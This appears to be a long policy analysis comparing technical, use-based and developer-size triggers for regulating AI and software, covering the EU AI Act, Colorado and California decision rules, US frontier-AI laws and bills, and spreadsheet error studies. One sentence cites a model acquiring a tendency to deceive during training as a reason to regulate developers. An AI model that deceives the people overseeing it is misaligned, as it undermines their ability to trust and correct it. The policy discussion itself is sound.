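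*AI or More?*, published by Oxford Law Blogs, proposes dropping "AI" from the EU's 2021 draft regulation and applying the rules to all digital technology, sorted by risk. It argues that the draft already covered calculators and decision trees. This fully technology-neutral approach would end the dispute over what "AI" means, but someone would have to sort every piece of software in Europe by risk.

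Technology-neutral rules have drawbacks. They must be worded generally enough to fit every technology, which leaves firms less sure of their duties. Some hazards also come with a particular technique, such as the overconfident probabilities of a learned classifier, and a neutral rule against them would burden tools that can't have the problem.

People disagree about what neutrality requires. Grady (2023) argues in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* that the Act's broad definition penalises technologies with no novel risks, and concludes that it should cover only specific AI approaches. Ebers also appeals to neutrality to argue that predictable software should carry lighter duties than machine learning. The disagreement is about what counts as an "equivalent effect". A points table and a neural network that both choose tenants do the same job, but their effects are not equivalent if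 one fails far more often.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Whether a system falls under the list depends mainly on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The same text classifier is therefore high-risk if it is sold for sorting job applications, but not if it is sold for sorting customer complaints. If a customer buys the complaints version and uses it to sort job applications, Article 25 treats the customer as the provider, with a provider's duties.

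The Act's list of uses is a consequence trigger, but it depends on a technical one, because it applies only to AI systems. The duties for listed uses are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026 but have been delayed to December 2027. The Act's outright bans, which also target particular uses, have applied since February 2025.

Ebers supports risk-based regulation but doubts that Annex III is risk-based. CCIA Europe, a technology-industry association, supported his research. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and he argues that the list measures neither, because it classes whole types of use as high-risk with no assessment of particular systems. He finds little evidence behind the choice of uses. The European Commission relied heavily on a public consultation and conceded that good data on harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the member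 states then added uses with little or no explanation.

Ebers therefore thinks the list is both too broad and too narrow. Software that finds duplicate records can fall under it merely because someone uses it in a listed area, and the provider then has to document why an exemption applies. Yet a care robot that talks with elderly patients can fall outside it. Ebers also criticizes the Act for ignoring benefits. Some opaque medical models are more accurate than transparent ones, and EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the accuracy justifies the opacity. He finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument.

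Some of this comes with using a list. To assess risk case by case, someone would have to estimate the chance and size of harm for each system, usually before it had any record of failures. With a list, the bank can look up credit scoring and see that it is covered. Ebers's criticism about evidence is stronger, since legislators can collect data before they write a list, and he points out that the Commission can amend Annex III without a new law. His complaint that the Act's definition of AI covers almost all software is weaker now that the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude ordinary spreadsheets and simple prediction.

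### Colorado and California on automated decisions

Colorado passed a law on "high-risk artificial intelligence systems" in 2024, but it never took effect. In April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, which was due to start on 30 June (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May, the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's regulations on automated decisions start the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). As of early December 2026, businesses are preparing for both sets of rules but don't yet have to follow either.

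PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is half right to describe the state's new act as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The act no longer depends on the term "AI", but the 2024 law already covered consequential decisions, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The duties changed more. The old law required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination. The new one requires them to tell people that they use an automated decision-making tool and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain the part the tool played. They must also let people correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. Colorado has kept a use-based trigger but attached it to a light form of oversight, which doesn't require anyone to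 test the tool before using it.

The trigger consists of three nested definitions. The bank's credit score, for example, counts as automated decision-making technology because it processes personal data and computes an output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Lending is one of seven covered domains, so a decision on a loan is a "consequential decision". Finally, the score must "materially influence" that decision, which means that it is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and that it affects the outcome, such as by ranking or scoring applicants.

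California sets a higher bar. Its rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business makes the decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the bank's loan officers do all this, Colorado's rules cover the credit score but California's don't. If they merely click to confirm, both states' rules cover it. The US government's test for its agencies' "high-impact" uses is whether the output is the principal basis for an outcome, which falls somewhere between the two.

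| | EU, Annex III | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of tool | "AI system" | Computation on personal data, with exclusions | Computation on personal data, with exclusions |
| Covered uses | Eight areas | Seven domains, including insurance and public benefits | Five domains |
| Influence on the decision | Set by intended purpose, with an exemption for minor roles | More than trivial, and affects the outcome | Replaces human decision-making |
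| Duties begin | December 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

Both states also limit their rules in ways that have little to do with harm. California's rules cover only businesses that have revenue above about $28 million a year, have personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado has no size limit, but it exempts most decisions by health-care organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, and it doesn't count fraud prevention as a consequential decision. A customer whose bank freezes their account because of a faulty fraud filter may be worse off than one refused a small loan, but only the customer refused the loan gets an explanation under the act.

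### When a spreadsheet comes back in

Colorado's act lists several everyday technologies that don't count as automated decision-making. It excludes calculators, databases and spell-checkers unconditionally, but excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models.

A spreadsheet can therefore lose its exclusion because of how it is used, if it rejects applicants automatically without anyone needing to analyse its output. It can also lose the exclusion because of the technique it uses, if someone adds a column that a language model fills in, however carefully people study the results. So although the law was written to avoid defining AI, it still uses a technical test to decide whether it covers some spreadsheets.

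Suppose a letting agency uses a spreadsheet that scores applicants by adding up points for income and rental history. An agent looks over the totals and nearly always picks the highest. The act probably doesn't cover this spreadsheet. If the agency replaces the formula with a small learned model that produces the same ranking, the act does cover it, although the same people get the flats. However, the agent can see and explain a points formula, which is an argument for a trigger based on technique.

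California also excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets, provided they don't replace human decision-making. That condition depends only on use, so the agency's two spreadsheets would be treated the same. This is more consistent, but the practical effect may be small, because either version is excluded if an agent properly reviews the totals. Colorado's unconditional exclusion of calculators is odder, because the act doesn't define "calculator" and a lender can use an online "affordability calculator" to turn a borrower away as firmly as with a credit score.

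A regime based on consequences covers only the consequences its drafters had in mind. None of these laws would cover the bank's reserve spreadsheet, even without the exclusions, because nobody uses it to make a decision about an individual. The same is true of the payment program, as long as it pays companies. Colorado's act doesn't cover the memo writer either, since it excludes tools that people use solely to draft or summarise material for human review. The act would cover the memo writer if it began producing recommendations that influenced lending. That leaves only the credit score, because these laws protect applicants, tenants and employees rather than the bank.

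### How much influence is enough?

Critics of use-based triggers say that words like "materially influence" are no clearer than "AI". The draft rules that Colorado's attorney general published in August 2026 give this criticism some support. They left the meaning of "non-de minimis" unresolved, as MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* pointed out. The attorney general's office also asked for views on two standards for presuming that a tool influenced a decision. In the view of Byte Back (2026), a law blog, companies would find the presumption easier to rebut under the second.

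The October draft adopted that second standard. Under the draft, the presumption applies if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies both to a reviewer who reaches the same answer unaided and to one who copies the machine.

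The objection is correct, but a company could address it. Suppose a bank's loan officers agree with the credit score on 95 of 100 applications. The bank could have them decide another 100 similar applications without seeing the score. If their decisions match the score 80 times, seeing it probably changes about 15 decisions in every hundred, and if they match 95 times, it probably changes very few. (The numbers are invented, and a real test would need more applications.) Only the bank can run this comparison, which is a good reason to presume that the score influences decisions and let the bank disprove it.

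Crenshaw also wants the rules to exempt tools that apply fixed "if-then" cut-offs, because such tools have no discretion. But a program that rejects every applicant with a score below 600 fully determines the outcome. Its lack of discretion makes it easier to predict and explain, but the refusal is no less serious if someone set the cut-off in the wrong place.

CCIA (2026) wants Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act whenever a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the output. This would make the test easier to apply, but an official can have full authority and never use it. In October, the privacy group EPIC and two other organisations pressed for stronger rules. The rules were still in draft at the hearing on 26 October, and the attorney general must adopt them by 1 January.

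A consequence trigger is still vague, but disputes over how to apply it are more useful. If the bank and the attorney general dispute whether the credit score influences lending, the evidence they gather will also help show how much damage a faulty score could do. They could settle whether a logistic regression "infers" without learning anything about its dangers.

### Who knows what the tool is for?

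A more serious problem is that firms classify their own uses. In Colorado, the company using a tool initially decides whether the tool materially influences decisions. Applicants learn about the tool from the company's notice, but a company that wrongly decides its tool isn't covered won't send one. Also, only companies with covered tools must keep records for three years. In the EU, a provider can declare that its system is not high-risk even if the law lists its use as high-risk.

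Outside checks are limited. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties. The office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave the state's department of law $46,190 for the first year of this work, assuming it would need two-fifths of one additional employee.

Technical triggers also rely on firms' honesty, since developers report their own training compute, but an auditor with access to the records can check that number. To audit a use, the auditor would have to find out how loan officers actually work, which may differ from the written procedure and change from month to month. The best reply is that other laws can expose a false classification. Colorado's act leaves the state's anti-discrimination law in place, so a rejected applicant who sues may uncover a tool that the company never disclosed, though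 the applicant must first suspect something.

The firm that builds a general-purpose model may not know how it is used. Colorado's AI act deals with this by dividing duties between developers and users. A developer has to supply documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed its tool for consequential decisions, or did something similar. The act doesn't cover a chatbot that informs or advises consumers if nobody intends it for such decisions and a usage policy forbids using it for them. If a landlord uses a general-purpose model to choose tenants anyway, the landlord takes on the duties.

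This is fair to developers, who can't watch every customer. But it puts the duty on someone who may lack the knowledge to carry it out. The landlord must explain the model's part in a refusal without knowing much about how it works, while the developer, which knows more, may have no duty to the landlord. The act partly allows for this by requiring the landlord to pass on details of the model and the data it used only as far as the developer has provided them.

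Ebers agrees that nobody can sort general-purpose models by use, and concludes that the EU's special duties for the largest ones don't belong in a risk-based law. That follows only if every risk comes from a particular use, but a flaw in a widely used model can cause harm through many uses at once. Schuett, by contrast, expects lists of applications to be of little help with future systems that match people across most intellectual work. For those systems, he would define dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to keep improving their own performance, which a developer could look for before it had any customers.

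## The case for combining triggers or counting the developer's size

Technical triggers and consequence triggers miss different tools, so an obvious response is to combine them. A regime can do this by covering only tools that meet both tests, which narrows its scope, or by covering every tool that meets at least one, which widens it.

### Requiring both tests or accepting either

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 tools, of which 50 are dangerous. Its technical test flags 60% of the dangerous tools and 15% of the harmless ones. Its test of use flags 80% of the dangerous tools and 10% of the harmless ones. The tests are independent within each group, so a tool's result on one test doesn't help predict its result on the other.

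If the organisation requires both tests to flag a tool, it catches 60% × 80% = 48% of the dangerous tools, which is 24. It also catches 15% × 10% = 1.5% of the harmless ones, or about 14. If it accepts a flag from either test, it misses only the dangerous tools that both tests miss, which is 40% × 20% = 8% of them. It therefore catches 46 dangerous tools and about 223 harmless ones.

| Trigger | Dangerous tools caught (of 50) | Harmless tools caught (of 950) | Share of reviews spent on dangerous tools |
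|---|---|---|---|
| Technique alone | 30 | 143 | 17% |
| Use alone | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Technique AND use | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Technique OR use | 46 | 223 | 17% |

The best row depends on the stakes. At the earlier figure of $10,000 per review, only the AND trigger saves more than it costs if reviewing a dangerous tool prevents $25,000 of losses a year, as with the payment program. If the review prevents $1 million a year, the OR trigger has the largest net savings. It overtakes the test of use alone when the prevented losses reach about $220,000 a year.

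In practice the tests are unlikely to be independent. The technical test catches 30 dangerous tools and the test of use catches 40. The AND and OR totals for dangerous tools always add up to 70, because a tool caught by both tests counts in both totals. More overlap therefore raises the AND total and lowers the OR total. If the test of use catches every dangerous tool that the technical test catches, AND finds 30 and OR finds 40. The OR trigger is then pointless, since the test of use finds the same 40 alone. With the least possible overlap, AND finds 20 and OR finds all 50.

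The invented bank is close to the second case, because its technical test misses the spreadsheet and the payment program and its consequence test catches both. A bank whose most important calculations are all statistical would be closer to the first. An organisation can find out which case it resembles by running both tests on a sample of its tools before it chooses.

Most existing rules that combine triggers use AND, so both conditions must be met. The EU's high-risk duties require an AI system and a listed use, and Colorado's require a computed output and a material influence on a consequential decision. US bank guidance in effect reserves strict review for tools that are both models and material. British and Canadian bank supervisors also combine technique with materiality. OR triggers, where either condition is enough, are rarer. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model can count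 as a systemic risk through its training compute or through the Commission's judgement of its capabilities. In Colorado, either automatic use or a language model is enough to end the exclusion for spreadsheets.

### Regulating the developer

Neither kind of combination helps much when nobody can measure how dangerous a model is or foresee what people will do with it. For the most advanced AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and leave open what the developer would have to do, which could range from publishing its test results to accepting inspections like those at nuclear plants.

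One argument for counting the developer's size is that training compute is hard to define. Suppose a developer's final training run takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under a threshold of 10²⁶, but an earlier attempt crashed and wasted another 2 × 10²⁵. If the wasted work counts, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the rule applies. It is also unclear whether to count the computation used to generate artificial training text, or to keep training a model after release. Two states could decide these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay under the threshold. A developer's size can be measured by its yearly spending, which changes more slowly than its methods and which legislators can understand without being experts.

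Another reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might own a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Or a spy might steal an unpublished training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, regulating drugs one by one makes sense because a drug that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later.

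A trigger based on the firm also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their systems, so a rule that applies to each new model has to define how large a change makes a model new. A covered firm could instead report, at regular intervals, any dangerous abilities it has found in any system it is training, storing or running.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the alternatives have worse faults. A user can do little about a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Rules on use can also apply very widely. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs and services. On their reading, it might have covered a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. For now, they also reject a trigger based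 on dangerous capabilities, because it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. Schuett's proposal to define these capabilities in law would have to deal with this problem.

Their own trigger still contains a technical test. The sample wording defines which spending counts by reference to "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and to abilities comparable with human cognition. Schuett found that kind of comparison too vague. But at $1 billion a year, few companies are likely to be in real doubt about whether the trigger covers them.

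A company might try to escape oversight by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. Their reply is convincing if the statute defines common control well. Ball has drafted a statute that does so, treating a 25% stake as control.

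Dangerous models from firms behind the leaders are a harder problem, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. If many developers could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, Ball and Ramakrishnan would want heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and possibly restrictions on who may own such models. The trigger misses these models because a spending threshold that keeps up with the leaders, like a rising compute threshold, will stop covering an ability once it becomes cheap, even if it is as dangerous as ever.

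### California, New York and Illinois

Legislators have so far preferred to combine developer size with model size. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Its supporters added the cost condition because the falling price of computation would otherwise have brought more and more models under the bill.

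California's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. As Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Some duties apply to every frontier developer, but most apply only to large ones, which meet both the compute and revenue thresholds.

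The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires all frontier developers to publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. A large developer that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

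Consequences affect what these duties require, but not who owes them. According to National Law Review's summary of the act, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

As the bill moved through the legislature, its revenue floor rose from $100 million to $500 million and legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The committee's earlier version would have started audits in 2030, to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

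New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same structure as California's law. In all three states, revenue matters only for the "large" tier, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The New York and Illinois acts both take effect at the start of 2027. The three laws differ mainly in the duties they impose. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's, which is 15 days in most cases and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, reviving an idea that California had dropped, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

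These laws miss several kinds of developer and model:

- **Rich laboratories without customers.** A company can raise billions from investors and train enormous models while selling nothing. It would owe the basic duties but no framework. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence set out in 2024 to sell no product until it had built superintelligence.
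- **Small but capable models.** OpenAI's o3-mini, which was probably below even the EU's threshold, matched the larger o1 at mathematics and coding within a few months, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. Even when its developer is large, California's framework duty applies only to frontier models, so a model like this stays outside it.
- **Companies that only use AI.** The invented bank trains no frontier model, so none of its four tools would be covered, whatever its lending staff did with the memo writer.

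The state laws' definitions of an incident leave another gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, while a federal draft of June 2026 does not. In California, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is hurt, which may happen months after the theft.

### Three bills in Congress

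In early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their common structure, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate trigger. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July with three tiers, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, and the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July tiers were as follows.

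| Tier | Condition | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or began to | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months | Published framework; yearly independent audit; registration |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside body |

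The basic tier improves on the June draft, which covered only developers with revenue above $50 million and so left out the rich laboratory with no customers. The July bill closed this loophole only partly, although *Congress moves at tech pace* credits it with closing the gap. The laboratory would have had to report incidents, and the Commerce Secretary could have halted its work after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But it still would not have needed a framework or an audit, because the "large" tier requires revenue as well as spending.

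Four invented developers show how much the choice of size matters. Assume that each has had the same revenue and spending for three years.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July) | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 5 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | $5 billion | Large | Very large | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $1.5 billion | Basic tier | Basic tier | Covered |
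| Retailer with one big model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 billion | $300 million | Large | Basic tier | Not covered |
| Maker of small distilled models | 5 × 10²⁴ | $800 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Revenue is a poor guide for the two developers in the middle. Under SB 53, the retailer must publish a framework because of its furniture and food sales, while the laboratory is exempt even though it spends five times as much on AI. AI spending is closer to what a regulator wants to know. The advantage of using it is smaller for a private company that publishes no accounts, since officials would need to see the company's books.

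The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) settles some of the questions about counting. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10²⁶ operations, and spending counts regardless of how the developer's accountants classify it. But the definition of "affiliate" refers only to control "through an intermediary", so read literally it might exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court might well read it more sensibly, but Ball's draft avoids the problem by covering both direct and indirect control.

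The July bill would also have let officials raise the thresholds but never lower them. It would have required officials to consider better algorithms when setting the thresholds, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His news release describes the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before either internal or external deployment. Requiring approval only at release would not by itself cover the in-house models that Kwon and Casper worry about.

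The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in other ways too. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended effects their models have on other people. Its main drawback, according to Hashim and colleagues, is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a bill for frontier models but gives no figure for compute, revenue or spending.

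All three bills apply only to frontier developers, and they let the government stop a model if it is judged dangerous. A dangerous model can therefore lead to stricter oversight of a company that is already covered, but it can't bring any other company under the rules.

In October the investor David Sacks attacked a draft AI safety bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The draft treats models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thinks this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, though some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above even 10²⁶ operations by 2030, which suggests that he is right about a trigger based on compute alone. Adding a condition on the developer's size would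 address much of his objection.

### Do combinations inherit the weaknesses of their parts?

Critics often complain that mixed triggers combine the faults of each test. A company has to calculate both its compute and its revenue, and neither measures danger. Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that developers can no longer rely on ever-larger initial training runs for progress. That would undermine rules that count the compute used in those runs, and adding a revenue test would not fix the problem.

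The complaint is half right, and which half depends on how the tests are combined. A trigger that requires both tests to be met misses every dangerous tool that either test misses, which is 26 of the 50 in the example, but it avoids most of their false alarms. If meeting either test is enough, the false alarms of both remain, but most of the misses are avoided.

The three state laws and the July FRONTIER Act all use a compute threshold for every tier, so they miss everything that such a threshold misses. Their revenue and spending conditions can only remove developers from the stricter tiers. These conditions exclude few companies at present, because a company that can afford 10²⁶ operations is usually large by other measures too. They will exclude more as computation gets cheaper, which is partly intended, since they exist to spare small firms.

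Legislators could cover some of the developers that a single trigger misses by accepting any one of several conditions, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. A law could, for example, cover any developer that has either trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or spent $1 billion on AI in a year. This would cover a wealthy laboratory that reached the frontier through better algorithms, but not the maker of small distilled models. To cover that company, officials would need a power like the European Commission's to designate a model by its capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further and have a federal centre develop a capability-based definition that it could update. It points out that the Commission can also change the EU's thresholds itself, while California's law only requires officials to reassess the definitions each year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's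 warning about capability triggers also applies to a capability-based definition.

A regime can also impose one duty on tools that meet either test and a stricter one on tools that meet both. In the example, the organisation could give all 269 tools that meet either test a $1,000 quick check each, and give the 38 that meet both a full review. That would cost about $650,000, compared with $2.7 million for reviewing all 269 in full. The 22 dangerous tools that meet only one test would get a quick check, and a reviewer who found something worrying could order a full review, but this makes those tools safer only if someone reads the checks.

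A second test also doesn't necessarily double the legal uncertainty. Under SB 53, a start-up with $10 million in revenue and no large affiliates knows it isn't a large developer, no matter how the state counts its failed training runs. It needs an exact compute figure only to find out whether the basic duties apply to it. Under an OR trigger, a company that clearly meets one condition knows it is covered and has no reason to argue about the other.

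## Whether simple tools do serious harm: spreadsheet studies and four failures

A technical trigger such as "Is it AI?" or "Is it a model?" makes sense only if tools that estimate or learn are more dangerous than tools that add up columns and follow rules. They would have to fail more often (a higher *p* in the earlier inequality), do more damage when they fail (a higher *L*), or both. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. The best evidence on simple tools comes from spreadsheets, which researchers have been checking for errors since the 1980s. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, cites a review of all 402 non-trivial spreadsheets in one organisation, in which 46% were rated important or very important.

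### What auditors find in working spreadsheets

People often say that 88% or 94% of spreadsheets contain errors. PlanGuru, a software company, reposted a 2013 news article that said "close to 90%" and credited a 2008 analysis. Such figures come from pooling small audits, and Raymond Panko, a professor of IT management at the University of Hawaii, did most of the pooling.

Panko's table from 2000 lists seven audits, which together found errors in 24% of the spreadsheets. (The table gives the total as 367 spreadsheets, but the audits in it add up to 347.) For the audits from 1997 onwards, the share is 91%, or 49 of 54. The overall figure is low mostly because it includes 273 spreadsheets that British tax officials examined in 1992. They reported only errors large enough to require more tax, and found such errors in 11%. Panko also thinks that most of the older audits used methods likely to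 miss the majority of errors.

Panko got the 94% figure by dropping the oldest audits and adding two newer ones, which gave 83 spreadsheets with errors out of 88. Thirty of the 88 were project-finance models. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) point out in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* that the auditors of those models had raised "issues" with early versions rather than counting errors in finished spreadsheets. The developers then revised the models six times on average. Without these models, the share of spreadsheets with errors falls only slightly, to 53 of 58, or 91%. But the average share of formula cells with errors falls from 5.2% to 1.3%, and that average is calculated from only 13 spreadsheets.

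The 88% appears to come from adding a later audit of 25 spreadsheets, 16 of which had errors. That makes 99 out of 113.

Powell and his colleagues at Dartmouth College also audited 50 spreadsheets themselves, drawn from companies, a bank, a college, a state agency and various websites. They defined six types of error and wrote a procedure for finding them. They trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours each to follow it, then reviewed every audited workbook themselves. They found errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets (again 94%) and in 1.79% of the 270,722 formulas. However, the most common error was a number typed straight into a formula, which is bad practice but often gives the right answer. When they counted only wrong results, the figures fell to 43 spreadsheets (86%) and 0.87% of formulas. The errors were also concentrated in some of the spreadsheets. On the broader count,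 nearly half had error rates below 2%, while one had a rate of 28%.

These rates are probably too low. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that the inspectors spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, including the time to run two checking programs and record the results. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko argues that inspectors need a thorough explanation of a spreadsheet's logic before they start, and that several should check the same spreadsheet independently because comparing their results shows how much each one misses. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they almost certainly undercounted errors. They couldn't question the developers, so they let some suspicious formulas pass, and they had no way to check most of the data.

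The sample is also not random. They asked for important spreadsheets that had been in use for some time, and left out very small ones and those with complex macros. Pryor (2008) warns in *Correctness is not enough* that older samples could be biased in either direction. Auditors may get the spreadsheets that people already suspect, or the most useful ones, which have already been checked the most.

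### How much the errors matter

An error can remain in a spreadsheet for years without affecting anything. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2008) therefore measured how much errors changed the results. Twenty-five volunteers at five organisations each supplied a spreadsheet. Two researchers audited each one and discussed every suspicious cell with its builder. They then corrected the confirmed errors and recorded how much the affected figures changed.

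Powell and colleagues raised 381 issues in 25 spreadsheets, and 117 turned out to be errors. Forty-seven of these changed nothing, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but the right cell held the same number. Of the 66 errors whose percentage effect they could calculate, 47 moved the figure by less than 10%. The largest error moved a figure by more than $110 million, and seven of the spreadsheets had at least one error worth more than $1 million. These amounts are changes in a cell, not losses, since the researchers didn't trace how the errors affected decisions. They suggest that devastating errors are rare, but only as a hypothesis.

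The share of spreadsheets with errors therefore depends heavily on what counts as one.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tax officials, 1992 | 273 | Errors that required more tax | 11% |
| Powell and colleagues, broad count | 50 | Any of six types, including bad practice | 94% |
| Powell and colleagues, strict count | 50 | Wrong results | 86% |
| Powell and colleagues, volunteers | 25 | Errors the developer confirmed | 64% |
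| Powell and colleagues, volunteers | 25 | Confirmed errors that changed a figure | 44% |

Non-trivial spreadsheet errors may be common, but estimates vary widely. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted a spreadsheet as wrong only if its results were off by at least 5%, and still found that 91% of 23 spreadsheets were wrong. Experienced auditors, however, told Panko that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, cite both figures and say that there is essentially no research on the impact of errors. Of the 44 managers who answered a question from Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), 25 thought spreadsheet errors were a significant threat to decisions.

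In the study of 25 spreadsheets, the researchers saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. One of the best spreadsheets was a rota for doctors and nurses, where a mistake could at worst give somebody too many shifts. Some of the most error-prone calculated a financial firm's tax liabilities, which ran to billions of dollars. This was an informal observation. The researchers didn't measure the stakes, and their own survey of users suggested the opposite. But if they are right, organisations won't necessarily check their most important spreadsheets unless someone makes them, which is an argument for a consequence trigger.

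The British tax agency already used a similar test for the thousands of spreadsheets its auditors received from small businesses. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that an auditor could stop if significant errors seemed unlikely, if their effect would be small, or if a full audit would take too many resources. These conditions correspond to *p*, *L* and *c* in the earlier inequality. The approach suited the agency because all the spreadsheets did the same kind of job and it could measure the harm in unpaid tax. A bank would find it harder to compare the harm from a misstated reserve with the harm from wrongly refusing a customer a loan.

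### How often people make errors and miss them

Auditors of working spreadsheets never know how many errors they have missed, but laboratory researchers can, because they set a problem with a known answer or plant the errors themselves. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) averages 14 experiments in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and reports an error rate of 3.9% of cells. In Panko's 2000 figures, 51% of the spreadsheets from such experiments were wrong, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

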